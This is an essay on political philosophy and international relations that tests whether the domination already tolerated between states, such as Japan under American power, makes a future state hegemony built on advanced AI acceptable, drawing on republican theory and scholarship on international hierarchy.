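# The argument that AI hegemony would only extend the domination states already accept

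## The argument and the words it depends on

Some people who expect AI to become very powerful hope that one well-meaning state, usually the United States, will develop it first and stay ahead. Critics object that such a state would dominate every other country, however well it behaved. The argument from the existing order is the reply that most countries already live under the power of stronger ones and get along well enough, so AI supremacy would only give them more of what they already accept.

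Countries like Japan make this reply persuasive. The United States keeps troops in Japan and promises to defend it, if necessary with nuclear weapons. The Japanese government holds most of its foreign reserves in dollars. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, but Japan cannot. A Japanese company that wants one of the strongest AI models usually rents access from an American firm, which has to obey American law. Japan could not easily get out of these arrangements, and the United States could change some of them without asking. Yet Japan is rich and democratic, and hardly anyone describes the Japanese as unfree.

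Estimates of how much AI will add to this are still forecasts. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes the AI world as bipolar, so no state has AI hegemony now. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, thinks American companies are likely to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). It warns in a post that the "middle powers", which include Britain, Japan and South Korea in its view, could end up as supplicants of the United States.

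The objection to benevolent AI hegemony is that a state can dominate other countries even if it treats them well. A country in Japan's position would keep its parliament and its prosperity only because a far stronger state chose to leave them alone, and that state could choose otherwise after its next election. Good treatment does not solve this, because the problem is the country's dependence on that choice. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, makes this argument about a superintelligent machine that wishes humanity well: "The pets of kind owners are still pets". The objection to AI hegemony applies the same argument to a government that commands such machines.

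The argument from the existing order answers it in four steps:

1. Most states already live under the unchecked power of other states.
2. That condition is tolerable.
3. AI hegemony would differ from it only in degree.
4. So domination is no decisive objection to AI hegemony.

The four steps deal only with the objection that remains once everyone grants that the hegemon is kind. Someone who accepts them all can still oppose AI hegemony because the race for it might start a war, or because the hegemon might turn cruel.

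Nobody seems to have set the argument out at length. It appears in passing comparisons, often made by people who do not draw its conclusion. In *Pause at least after unipolarity*, David Matolcsi (2026) hopes that if one side wins a war over AI, it will let other nations keep their sovereignty, as Japan did after the Second World War. (Japan was first occupied for more than six years.) A reader commenting on his post pointed to the year 2000, when the United States had no serious rival and policed the world system without being a formal world government. *The perpetual technological cage* makes a similar comparison as a warning that the first countries with superintelligence will stop others from following, as the first nuclear powers tried to do with non-proliferation treaties. The four steps therefore reconstruct what such comparisons would have to mean to answer the objection. A person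 who brings up Japan or the year 2000 may believe only one or two of them.

### Domination without interference

Republican theory, the school of political philosophy behind the objection (unrelated to the American party), rejects the idea that freedom means nobody interferes with you. Its stock example is a kind slave-owner who mostly leaves his slaves alone, though the law lets him treat them as he pleases. By that definition, his slaves are fairly free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* draws out a stranger consequence. A slave who learns to read his master's moods, and so avoids more and more beatings, would be growing freer over time. Republicans think this is plainly wrong, because although the slave is better off, his master has as much power over him as before.

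A master therefore holds a position of domination whether or not he interferes. Sparrow quotes a 1997 definition by the philosopher Philip Pettit, who has done the most to develop this view. It says that one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Freedom is then the absence of domination, or as Pettit (2024) puts it in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, "not being subject to the will of another, even a benevolent other".

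The example also applies to countries. An imperial power may govern a colony so lightly that its people hardly notice, and a government of their own might pass more laws and collect more taxes. Republicans still say that independence makes the colonists freer. In 1769 Joseph Priestley wrote of the lightly governed American colonies that a power which can compel people to pay one penny can compel them to pay their last. The argument from the existing order is about the domination of states as corporate bodies, which Dorothea Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, calls "international domination" and distinguishes from domination that reaches individuals across borders.

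In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit holds that the domination of a state matters because of its effect on citizens, not in itself. If outsiders can impose their will on a democratic government, its citizens no longer fully control it, and the outsiders have power over their lives through that government.

Much of the argument depends on what makes power unchecked, or "arbitrary" in Pettit's older vocabulary, and republicans give two answers. Frank Lovett thinks power is not arbitrary if effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain it. Pettit thinks the people subject to power must control it themselves. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them on less than twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her the keys, but only on her instructions, so he does not dominate her.

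The two answers differ on a hegemon that binds itself. Suppose the leading AI state wrote public rules for its conduct, entirely in its own favour, and set up independent judges to enforce them. Lovett describes a domestic version of this, in which a privileged group agrees to put its privileges in writing because it loses little by doing so, and he counts the change as a reduction in domination. The change is less reassuring on Pettit's account, since other states would still live under terms set by someone else.

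A bare promise would satisfy neither of them. Forethought offers one of the more hopeful proposals for a world with a single AI leader, suggesting that middle powers press for a superintelligence designed not to help the United States crush them. It concedes that the design would bind only if Washington could not get round it by retraining the system, switching it off or building another, which means permanently handing military and political power to AI. In republican theory nothing weaker would do, because a safeguard that the hegemon can remove at will still leaves the others dependent on its good behaviour. But a binding design brings back Sparrow's worry, because everybody, Americans included, would then live at the mercy of the AI.

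### Hegemony and decisive strategic advantage

Hegemony is one state's lasting predominance over others that remain formally independent. AI hegemony rests on a lead in advanced AI that the others cannot match. Advocates of American primacy seldom use the word "hegemony" in public and more often say "leadership". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, that only American leadership offers a realistic path to a regime that prevents the spread of superintelligence. The physicist Max Tegmark reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that, in some private conversations, people use "hegemony" for the strategy that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls an "entente".

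Decisive strategic advantage is a stronger notion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014 for a lead in technology and other things "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats Amodei's "robust military superiority" and Aschenbrenner's "decisive economic and military advantage" as other names for the same thing. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) uses Bostrom's definition and adds that the first project to gain this advantage would determine what happens next in the world. Whether it gave power back to others would be its own choice.

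Bostrom and Pettit use "domination" differently. Bostrom means actually running the world, which a state could have the means to do and never attempt. For Pettit, having the capacity is enough. The United States arguably came near having such means between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the atom bomb. Americans seriously discussed exploiting the monopoly, as Dialogue Review recounts, but did not use it to make their country a world government. On Pettit's definition, a state with a decisive strategic advantage would dominate all the others from the day it acquired the advantage, unless something outside its own will held it back, in which case the advantage would not be decisive. Republican definitions therefore leave little dispute about whether such a state dominates, but they leave open whether today's strong states already do so to a lesser degree.

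### Influence, dependence and domination

Influence, dependence and domination are separate conditions, but people on both sides of the debate talk about America's influence over Japan, or Japan's dependence on America, as if these were milder words for domination. Much of the plausibility of the argument from the existing order comes from treating the three as interchangeable.

A state has influence over another when it can affect what the other decides while leaving the other's options as they were. For example, American officials use influence if they give Japan good reasons to tighten its rules on chip exports and so persuade it to do so. Threats and lies are not influence, because Pettit counts penalizing or misrepresenting an option as interference.

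A state's dependence on a relationship is its exit cost, meaning what it would lose by leaving, given its best alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates Lovett's early work on this with a worker who can easily find another job just as good, so his boss has little hold over him despite being able to fire him. Likewise, Japan depends on American AI models only to the extent that replacing them would hurt it. Dependence can also be mutual. Forethought's plan for the middle powers starts from the fact that the United States needs their help, particularly their chips and semiconductor equipment, to stay ahead of China.

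Domination also requires unchecked power. Suppose Washington can order American firms to cut off their Japanese customers' access to AI models whenever it likes, and no court, treaty or fear of retaliation would restrain it. Then the United States dominates Japan in this respect even if the service is never interrupted. An enforceable treaty against the cut-off would remove most of the domination, although Japan would depend on the models as much as before. A good rival supplier would have a similar effect by making it easier for Japan to switch. Both would serve the republican aim, which is to reduce the master's power rather than to make him kinder.

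Influence and dependence are common and mostly harmless, and trade could hardly exist without them. An example supports step 1, that most states already live under unchecked power, only if it involves the kind of power Washington has before the treaty. That is much harder to show than Japan's dependence on American software.

Theorists also worry about the opposite mistake of finding domination everywhere, which they call the problem of "cheap domination". Keith Dowding pointed out that for any person there is always some coalition of other people who could stop him from doing what he wants. If that possibility counts as domination, nobody can escape it, and it makes no sense to complain about it. The usual answer is to count only groups that have organised themselves to act together or are close to doing so. The argument from the existing order can sound like the same worry applied to states,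 but its defenders have to say that present domination is real and that people have learned to live with it. If they dismiss it as cheap domination, they give up step 1 and have nothing left to compare AI hegemony with.

### Who disputes which step

People who think freedom is only the absence of interference can reach the conclusion without the argument from the existing order. On their view, a hegemon that never interferes takes away nobody's freedom, so the objection does not arise. The argument is for people who find some force in the kind-master example and want an answer to it.

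Anyone among them who thinks that Japan depends on the United States but has enough protection in treaties, or in its own usefulness, will reject step 1. Pettit would not reject it, or at least not entirely. He proposes a "straight-talk test" for whether peoples are free in their dealings with one another: their representatives can speak plainly, and none of them has to adopt "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant". He admits that the actual world falls far short of his ideals. He disputes step 2, that the condition is tolerable, though he allows that people may have to settle for an approximation of those ideals in the meantime. The disagreement therefore depends on what "tolerable" means. People can bear a condition while working to end it, but the argument requires something closer to acceptance, because the present order is its standard for judging the next one.

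Other opponents of step 2 rely less on theory. Nonzero's *Winning the AI race could be bad* lists American uses of force and acts of "economic strangulation", then asks whether an extraterrestrial observer would be sure that China would do more damage than the United States with planet-wide hegemony. This also challenges the assumption of kindness, because if the objection succeeds, a kind master was never one of the options.

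Matolcsi disputes step 3, the claim that AI hegemony would differ only in degree. Replying to the reader who had cited the year 2000, he wrote that the supremacy he expects from AI would be "a stronger and more stable thing", something like a worldwide monopoly on violence. He argued that in 2000 the United States would have struggled to stop China by force, since China had nuclear weapons and Russia might have stepped in. Most theorists agree that domination comes in degrees, so step 3 is at least coherent. Whether it is true depends on how far AI would remove such checks.

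A reader can also grant the first three steps and still reject the conclusion. A tenant may put up with a landlord who can raise the rent at will but refuse one who can also read his letters and decide whom he marries. The two landlords' powers differ only in degree, but that does not settle how much power the tenant should accept.

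## The case that unequal power among states is already accepted

The best evidence that weaker states accept American power, rather than just endure it, comes from David Lake and G. John Ikenberry, American scholars of international relations. Neither built his theory with AI in mind. Lake argues that weaker states get something valuable in return for complying. Ikenberry argues that a very strong state can make its power acceptable by limiting how it uses that power.

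### Hierarchy as an exchange

Most scholars in the field call international politics anarchic, meaning that no government stands above the states. Lake agrees, but thinks that relationships between two states need not be anarchic. A governor gets her authority from a constitution that existed before she took office, but authority can also grow out of a bargain with no law behind it. Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, finds such bargains between states. The dominant state supplies order, meaning protection from violence, reasonably secure property and some assurance that others will keep their promises. The subordinate state obeys the commands needed to maintain that order and regards them as legitimate. When both states see the arrangement this way, the dominant state has a right to give certain orders and to punish refusal.

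The bargain can cover a lot or a little. A country might accept its protector's right to forbid an alliance with a rival, but not a right to order it into a war. Lake therefore treats hierarchy as a scale that rises with the number of actions the dominant state can legitimately command. Full sovereignty lies at one end and empire at the other, with spheres of influence and protectorates in between. This helps the argument from the existing order, because its defender can put AI hegemony a little further up a scale that already includes Japan.

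The bargain also restrains the dominant state, which keeps its authority only while others recognise it. Lake says that the countries that comply will withdraw their recognition if it stops protecting them. It need not rescue every one, since an ally that can count on rescue may pick fights, but it must protect enough of them that they expect to gain on average. In his book *Hierarchy in International Relations* he adds that a dominant state must convince its subordinates that it will not abuse its authority, which gives it a reason to act through multilateral bodies. This is a fairly good answer to the example of the kind slave-owner, whose slaves have no recognition to withdraw. A state that throws away its authority still has its army, but taking by force what others used to give it is expensive.

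Some of these bargains are not very voluntary. Lake says that a dominant state can threaten to side with one neighbour against another until both accept its lead, and that in extreme cases it can threaten force. Not every subordinate has to agree, because once enough states in a region recognise the dominant state, their support lets it punish one that does not. In 1962 the Organization of American States declared Marxism-Leninism incompatible with the inter-American system, with only Cuba voting against, and two years later it voted for mandatory trade sanctions on Cuba.

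In *Indirect Rule* (2024), Lake describes how Washington often supports one friendly faction in a subordinate state, which in exchange adopts the policies Washington prefers. The political scientist Benjamin Fordham points out in a review that this leaves the opposing faction worse off and is likely to make it hostile to the United States. So when a state accepts American leadership, the acceptance may come only from the people in charge.

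### What Lake measured

Lake tested his theory on the United States for the period 1950 to 2000, using an index of security hierarchy and an index of economic hierarchy, each the sum of two indicators.

For security, he uses the number of American troops in a country relative to its population, and how far the country relies on America's network of alliances. He calculates the second figure by counting the country's allies that are not American allies, adding one for the country itself, and dividing one by the total. A country scores 1 if all its allies are American allies, 0.2 if four are not, and zero if it has no alliance with America.

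For economics, he rates how tightly a country ties its currency to the dollar on a four-step scale, from a floating exchange rate to using the dollar itself. He then takes the country's trade with the United States as a share of its GDP and subtracts the same figures for its trade with the other permanent members of the Security Council.

On Lake's indices for 1995, Panama is the country most subordinate to the United States in security, and Canada is the most subordinate economically. Canada's ranking helps the argument from the existing order, since few people think of Canadians as a subject people. But the indices measure dependence, and Lake infers acceptance from it. He takes a government's long failure to find other trading partners as a sign that it tacitly accepts American influence, though it could also mean that the government has no alternative.

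Lake's main finding in *Escape from the State of Nature* (2007) is that states in hierarchical relationships spend significantly less on defence, relative to GDP, than other states do. He concludes that "subordination pays". In a later article, he adds that subordinate states are more open to trade, especially with one another, and that the United States is more likely to help them in a crisis. They are also more likely to follow it into war, as nearly all of Latin America did in both world wars, usually without sending many soldiers.

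Williams, in *Rules and Enforcement*, an online course text, re-ran the defence test on Lake's data with a different statistical model. After he controlled for wealth, democracy, military strength, other alliances and current disputes, security hierarchy still went with lower defence spending. By the coefficient he reports, a rise of 0.1 on the security index goes with a fall of about 14 per cent in the share of GDP spent on defence. Like Lake, he found no significant effect of economic hierarchy. So American protection saves countries money on defence, but tying a currency to the dollar does not seem to.

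Williams also asked whether subordinate states start fewer military disputes. In his model, a country at the bottom of the security index has up to an 8 per cent chance of starting one in a given year, and a country near the top has less than a 1 per cent chance. He warns that he has not done many of the checks these results need.

The finding on defence is weaker for NATO members, the allies people mention most. In *Regions of Hierarchy and Security*, Allen, Flynn and VanDusky-Allen (2015) used records of American troop deployments from 1950 to 2005 and found that most countries with American troops have lower defence burdens only when their neighbours host American troops too. NATO members spend more on defence when the United States sends them more troops. The researchers suggest that NATO members are strong enough to produce security jointly with the United States, and so can better resist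 its demands to give up sovereignty. If this is right, NATO is a mild case of hierarchy.

Lake also compares eight regions of the world. North America and Western Europe, where American hierarchy is strongest on average, are the most peaceful. In South Asia, the Middle East and Southern Africa, where it is weak, states still seriously fear war. He contrasts Argentina and Brazil, which learned to manage their rivalry under American protection, with India and Pakistan, which did not. His main exception is ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which developed almost entirely outside American hierarchy. Eight regions are too few to separate the effects of American protection from those of wealth or democracy.

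The regional figures also limit step 1 of the argument, the claim that most states already live under unchecked power. Lake finds almost no American security hierarchy in South Asia, Southern Africa or the former Soviet Union. Williams finds that most countries are under some American authority, but few are under a high degree of it. Step 1 therefore covers "most states" only if it includes some weak cases or counts other dominant powers, such as Russia among its neighbours.

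### A hegemon that binds itself

In a short review of Lake, Ikenberry describes Lake's hierarchies as bargains in which colonies and modern allies give up different amounts of sovereignty. Ikenberry's own theory is about why a hegemon would commit itself to any agreement.

A state that wins a great war can do almost as it likes for a while, but its lead will shrink. In *After Victory* (2001), Ikenberry argues that a far-sighted winner gives up some of its freedom to get an order that will still suit it when it is weaker. It joins institutions that limit what it can do to others, and the others agree to rules that it largely wrote. Weaker states have reason to agree because they fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them, and institutions make both less likely. He compares this to a constitution, under which people can accept losing an election because the winners cannot use office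 to ruin them.

Ikenberry thinks democracies can make this offer more credibly than other states. Foreigners can follow their debates and lobby their officials, and a democracy cannot easily reverse its policy in secret. A Japanese diplomat in Washington can lobby Congress as well as the president, so Japan has some say in how the United States uses its power.

Ikenberry draws his evidence from the settlements after the wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945, and after the Cold War. The powers of 1815, most of them autocracies, managed only a loose system of consultation. Woodrow Wilson wanted much stronger institutions in 1919, but the Senate kept the United States out of the League of Nations. After 1945 the United States had a far larger lead and its main partners were democracies, and this settlement produced NATO, the alliance with Japan and the postwar economic institutions. Ikenberry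 also notes that NATO survived the Soviet Union. If its members had joined only to balance against Moscow, they should have drifted apart once the threat was gone. Four settlements are too few to prove a general theory, and habit or a lingering fear of Russia might also explain why NATO lasted. Still, the United States accepted some limits for half a century as the world's strongest state, and its allies stayed with it.

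Recent events are harder for Ikenberry's theory to explain, because they show that international institutions do not bind a new American president very tightly. Brookings' *Whose rules?* describes how the Trump administration, from the first weeks of 2025, imposed sweeping tariffs on allies and rivals alike and signalled that it was willing to flout the UN Charter.

### From American primacy to a lead in AI

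Leopold Aschenbrenner made the early case for an American lead in superintelligence in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He illustrates such a lead with the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology, and it destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 deaths, compared with an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and could even defeat nuclear weapons, for example if tiny drones found and sabotaged them.

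He wants the United States to have this power partly because of its record. "We owe our peace and freedom to American economic and military preeminence," he writes, and he expects much worse from a Chinese Communist Party with superintelligence. He also cites the precedent of the United States offering other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they accepted a regime against the spread of nuclear weapons. American military power ultimately backed that regime. He calls this the only path "that's been shown to work".

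Aschenbrenner's plan for AI follows the same pattern. He argues that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. This is close to Lake's exchange of order for compliance, although Aschenbrenner expects the others to agree because they will have no other option.

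He calls such a lead a situation "unseen since the advent of the atomic era", in which those with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. He also thinks anyone who had this power would find it hard to resist using it, and he puts his hope in the American constitutional tradition. A defender of the argument from the existing order can use his precedent and his promised benefits, but needs other support for step 3, the claim that AI hegemony differs only in degree, because he does not make that claim.

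Dario Amodei's proposal of October 2024, the "entente" that Tegmark criticises, calls for a coalition of democracies to achieve military superiority with AI and to offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

In a January 2026 note on world government and artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans at most kinds of thinking), Forethought says that if the first AGI project might become a de facto world government, it would rather have several democracies run it than one state, so that the others could resist if one of them turned authoritarian. It suggests an interim agreement that the members would renegotiate after some years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat once did. Votes would be unequal,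 because if every country had one vote, around a hundred small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

Forethought also argues that including the whole world would add less than people might think. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, and then including all eight billion people multiplies it by less than a hundred. This comparison counts the people whose values shape the project but does not address how free everyone else would be. Countries outside the coalition would get major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty, partly because they might otherwise steal the AI or attack the project. Forethought holds these views weakly and does not claim that such a coalition would be best all things considered. Its proposal partly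 resembles Ikenberry's self-binding, but the members would bind one another much more firmly than they would bind themselves to outsiders.

### Three versions of the argument

People can use this material to argue for different conclusions. They might say that the objector is inconsistent, that she is comparing AI hegemony with the wrong thing, or that the dependent countries would be better off.

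The consistency version of the argument starts from what the objector already accepts. If AI hegemony is wrong because it gives one state unchecked power over others, then NATO and the dollar's role seem wrong for the same reason. NATO's supreme commander in Europe is always an American general who reports to the president, and by 2000 thirteen countries had given up an independent monetary policy by adopting the dollar or locking their currencies to it. An objector who supports these arrangements has to give up the principle that such power is wrong or explain what makes AI different.

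The best support for the consistency version of the argument is how states have behaved over decades. Many asked for American protection, and few that had it tried to leave. According to an undergraduate thesis (Widjaja 2019), Lake notes that countries subordinate to the United States have not tried to balance against it, although realist theory predicts that they would. The recent decline in American restraint can also support this version. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, a commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wrote that Washington had not changed its behaviour towards allies and adversaries, "only its honesty about it". If so, America's allies had already been accepting a rougher kind of power. The consistency version does not require the present order to be good, and it would not persuade someone who opposes AI hegemony and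 also wants to leave NATO.

In the baseline version of the argument, the fair comparison for AI hegemony is the world as it is, or whatever would replace it. Objectors tend to compare it with a world of free and equal states, which has never existed. *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (2026) discusses a speech at Davos in January 2026 in which Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said that the idea of a rules-based order was always "partially false" because the strongest powers exempted themselves when it suited them. Belgium, for example, could not defeat the United States today, and it is not obvious what freedom Belgium would lose if the United States became strong enough to defeat China as well.

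The record of other dominant powers also supports the baseline version. Krugman, in *Even Kaisers need allies*, writes that the Pax Americana stands out among the world's empires for its subtlety and restraint. He limits this claim to rich democracies, and says that American power did not look so benign to Mohammed Mossadegh in Iran or Salvador Allende in Chile. Lake's comparison of regions supports the baseline version because regions without American hierarchy usually had fear of war or somebody else's leadership instead.

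According to the benefit version, dependent countries would gain enough to make the arrangement worthwhile. Lake's evidence on defence spending, trade and help in a crisis supports this directly. So does Carney's further remark that American hegemony had helped provide public goods such as open sea lanes. Advocates of a lead in AI think there would be far more to share. Aschenbrenner thinks economies could plausibly grow by tens of per cent a year, and he, Amodei and Forethought all want outsiders to share in what AI produces. A defender of the benefit version can admit that dependent countries would lose some independence and still recommend the deal, much as a person might sign a restrictive contract for a very good salary.

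## What republican theorists say about the present order

Pettit does not think that consent or a good salary removes a master's power. In the interview *What Is Republicanism?* (geopolitique.eu, 2024), he recalls that foreigners sometimes persuaded elite Romans to take them to Rome in return for their service as slaves. Roman republicans condemned these contracts. The foreigner had agreed to the bargain and may have gained by it, but he still had a master.

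Lake's exchange of order for compliance can look like a contract of this kind. But Pettit does not object to every limit that a state accepts, and he distinguishes constraints that a state endorses, for instance by signing a treaty, from those that outsiders impose. Republican theorists judge an agreement by the power each party has over the other after signing. If Japan can hold the United States to the terms, or leave without serious harm, the agreement binds them both. If only Washington can rewrite the terms, the United States dominates Japan even though Japan consented.

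### The liberties of a free people

Pettit models his standard for states on his standard for persons. To be free, a person needs protection in certain basic liberties, such as speech, religion and choice of work, which everyone in a society can exercise at the same time. She does not need the power to do whatever she likes. A free people likewise needs protection in its "sovereign liberties", the choices that all peoples can enjoy at the same time.

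The liberties Pettit would grant states exclude interference with other peoples by military, economic or diplomatic means, except perhaps in retaliation. They also exclude one-sided exploitation of shared goods such as fishing stocks. This is much less than the princes of Europe claimed after the seventeenth-century treaties of Westphalia, which entitled each of them to do more or less as he wished inside his own borders. Pettit offers no finished list and expects one to emerge from long debate and compromise among states.

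These liberties also need protection. Inside a country, the law deters people from interfering with one another. Pettit wants a common international order to do the same between states, with states jointly defining and policing the liberties. He also thinks weaker states should combine against stronger ones, because the strong may have undue influence over global bodies.

In his discussion of aid, Pettit says that a single generous protector state cannot take the place of this order, because it might make the people it helps dependent on its goodwill and so dominate them. The same reasoning applies to the share in AI's benefits that Aschenbrenner and Amodei want to offer other countries, if the leaders in AI could withdraw it at will.

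Pettit admits that he has no abstract measure of how much protection is enough. For persons he uses an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. For peoples he uses a "straight-talk test", which he concedes is less vivid and persuasive. Representatives may bargain as shrewdly as they like, but they should not have to plead and are not entitled to speak as masters. He counts only obstacles that people could remedy over the long run, so a country does not fail the test just because it is small.

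### Japan's tariff talks

Japan's trade negotiations with the United States in 2025 are a fair case for applying the test. That spring the Trump administration announced tariffs of 24 per cent on Japanese goods in general and 25 per cent on cars. Japan's chief negotiator, Ryosei Akazawa, went to the White House, posed in a "Make America Great Again" cap and told reporters he was grateful that the president had met someone so far below him in rank.

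In May the finance minister, Katsunobu Kato, said on television that Japan's large holdings of American government debt were a card it could play. Within days he said Japan did not plan to threaten a sale. In July the prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, told an election rally that Japan would not let itself be looked down on and had to speak up even to an ally. Two weeks later the two governments agreed on a 15 per cent tariff, and Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States. Under a memorandum they signed in September, the American president chooses the projects. Japan may decline to finance one, but the United States may then raise tariffs on Japanese goods.

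Akazawa's behaviour is weak evidence, because a minister does rank below a president and leaders of stronger countries than Japan have flattered Donald Trump. Kato's retreat is better evidence, because he mentioned a real source of Japanese leverage and then withdrew the implied threat. Ishiba did speak plainly, but he was addressing Japanese voters.

The memorandum is the clearest sign of domination, because it lets the president penalise a refusal. In the interview with geopolitique.eu, Pettit uses the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's comparison of a free choice to a set of open doors, and adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close one. Japan's door to refusal is open, but the president could close it.

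On tariffs, at least, Japan seems to fail the test. A defender of the existing order could reply that a country may charge what it likes on goods entering its own market, so Japan lost nothing that belonged to it. Pettit's unfinished list does not define where control over one's own trade ends and economic interference begins. But the United States had accepted limits on its tariffs as a member of the World Trade Organization. The organisation's appeals body had heard no new cases since the end of 2019 because Washington blocked the appointment of its judges, so Japan had a common order to appeal to, but the stronger party had disabled the part that could have enforced it.

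### Why the domination of a state matters

Pettit holds that the domination of a state matters only because of how it affects the state's citizens. If Japan can avoid higher tariffs only by having its public lenders finance projects that an American president picks, then Japanese voters' lives are partly under the power of someone they cannot vote out.

In the eighteenth century, British politicians said the American colonists had no special grievance, since people in Britain had to obey Parliament too. Republicans replied that the British lived under laws framed by their own government, while the colonists lived under laws framed by a foreign one. The reply also works against a hegemon that applies the same AI rules at home and abroad. If the United States were the hegemon, Americans and Japanese might obey identical rules, but only Americans could vote for the people who wrote them.

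*Free states for free citizens!?* quotes the historian Quentin Skinner as saying that you can live as a freeman "if and only if you live in a free state".

### Peoples without a representative state

Many governments do not answer to their people, and Pettit treats these differently. He thinks only a "representative" state, roughly one that its people control or that at least does not oppress them, has a claim of its own against outside domination. He once wrote that treating an oppressive state's independence as an ideal "would be madness", because it could license murder. Outside control over such a state might even leave its people freer.

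In *The Domination of States*, Gädeke accepts that individuals are what ultimately matters but rejects this exception. She imagines a small dictatorship next to a far stronger state. Rebels overthrow the dictator and try to build a free country, but they can build only what the neighbour will tolerate. The neighbour therefore held power over the people even under the dictator, because it could limit what they might make of their state once they controlled it.

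She makes a similar point about the International Monetary Fund and other lenders that demand reforms in exchange for urgently needed loans. Citizens can at least protest against their own bad government, but they have no comparable influence over these lenders.

Gädeke also asks who would decide that dominating a bad state does more good than harm. If the powerful state decides this alone, it is already using the power that needs justifying. She does not rule out intervention, but concludes that common institutions should authorise it. Such institutions are often missing or blocked, so her argument gives little help to people who have to choose between a local tyrant and a foreign master.

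Gädeke's view makes it harder to use the acceptance of American power as evidence. Lake's later work suggested that acceptance may come only from the faction that Washington supports. If Gädeke is right, an autocrat's contentment with his protector does not show that his people tolerate the arrangement, and the claim not to be dominated is theirs. By the same reasoning, if a lead in AI let the United States dictate terms to the Chinese Communist Party, the United States would dominate the Chinese people as well.

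### Globalisation and power without a master

In *What is a Free State?*, the political theorists Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni argue that globalisation creates several kinds of unchecked power, which companies as well as states can use to dominate a country. This leaves the country's citizens exposed to domination too. Laborde and Ronzoni give states a central role but are deeply critical of the status quo.

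Ronzoni (2024), in *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?*, describes how a multinational company can press a poor country's government to keep labour standards low, then weaken protections in richer countries by threatening to move there. Often the company doesn't need to threaten anyone, because governments know it could leave, so they adjust their laws in advance. Tax competition can work the same way. She thinks a country can therefore have regular elections and formal independence while its most important decisions are in practice made elsewhere.

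Her remedy is for peoples to govern together on whatever protects their joint freedom and separately on everything else. That would need many international arrangements, such as agreed controls on the movement of capital. She does not propose a world state, since she thinks republics need to be fairly small, or a return to old-fashioned sovereignty.

This account supports step 1 of the argument from the existing order less than it first appears to. Step 1 is the claim that most states live under the unchecked power of other *states*, but many of Ronzoni's examples involve companies. A government that fears losing a factory is not necessarily under the power of another government.

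In tax competition, each country may cut its rates because the others might, though no one planned it or can stop it. The philosopher Mark Rigstad argues that Pettit cannot deal with cases like this because Pettit treats domination as something identifiable agents impose, intentionally or negligently. Rigstad also thinks Pettit exaggerates how separate peoples are and how far a state can secure its citizens' freedom by itself. In *Domination and Global Political Justice*, Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore likewise allow for structural domination, in which people suffer from the overlapping and perhaps unintended effects of many agents' actions.

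Pettit says that only agents can dominate, but that structures can make it easier for them to do so, and that fighting domination will often mean changing the structures first. His account covers trade rules that give one country power over another, but not tax competition that nobody controls. He would probably have to call that some other sort of injustice or misfortune.

The dispute affects how much domination a defender of the argument can cite. If structural cases count, nearly every state is dominated in some way and step 1 looks strong, although the defender would have to drop its wording about "other states". If only agents can dominate, the defender has to find particular states with unchecked power over particular others, as in Japan's tariff talks. AI hegemony would count as domination on either view, because an identifiable state would hold the power.

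### Two republican answers

Some republicans will say that step 2 is false, because present domination is an injustice however well people have learned to live with it. Pettit, Gädeke, Laborde and Ronzoni all criticise the present order, so an argument that appeals to it relies on something they already reject. The benefits of American protection do not remove the injustice because, as Buckinx and colleagues point out, even a just distribution of goods may result from the kindness of someone who dominates the recipients.

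Another republican answer is that step 1 is overstated, because others partly check much of the power that strong states hold. Pettit expects that a state that openly disregards other peoples' freedom will lose their esteem, and with it some of its influence. Gädeke, who is more wary of international bodies, reports that Pettit regards them as relatively accountable, since membership is voluntary and members have many ways to contest what these bodies do. Ikenberry's evidence also supports this answer, since the United States tied itself into alliances and institutions that gave its partners some say. Even in 2025, Japan got a lower tariff than the one it was facing, partly because Washington wanted Japanese investment.

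These answers weaken each other. The checks that a republican cites against step 1 make the present order look less unjust, which helps step 2, and the cases of domination she cites against step 2 are also evidence for step 1. She could cite the tariff deal against step 1 as a bargain that Japan improved by negotiating, or against step 2 as a penalty that the president sets. If she does both without further explanation, the defender can fairly accuse her of changing her position to suit the argument.

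A republican can condemn the unchecked part of American power and still value the checks on the rest, because the present order can dominate a state in some matters and not in others. A worker's union, for example, might be able to stop her manager from cutting her pay but not from dismissing her. The manager then dominates her with respect to her job but not her pay. Her position is unjust, but it would be worse without the union. Japan is in a similar position. Washington can restrict access to the American market almost at will, but it has much less control over what Japanese newspapers print or whom the Japanese elect.

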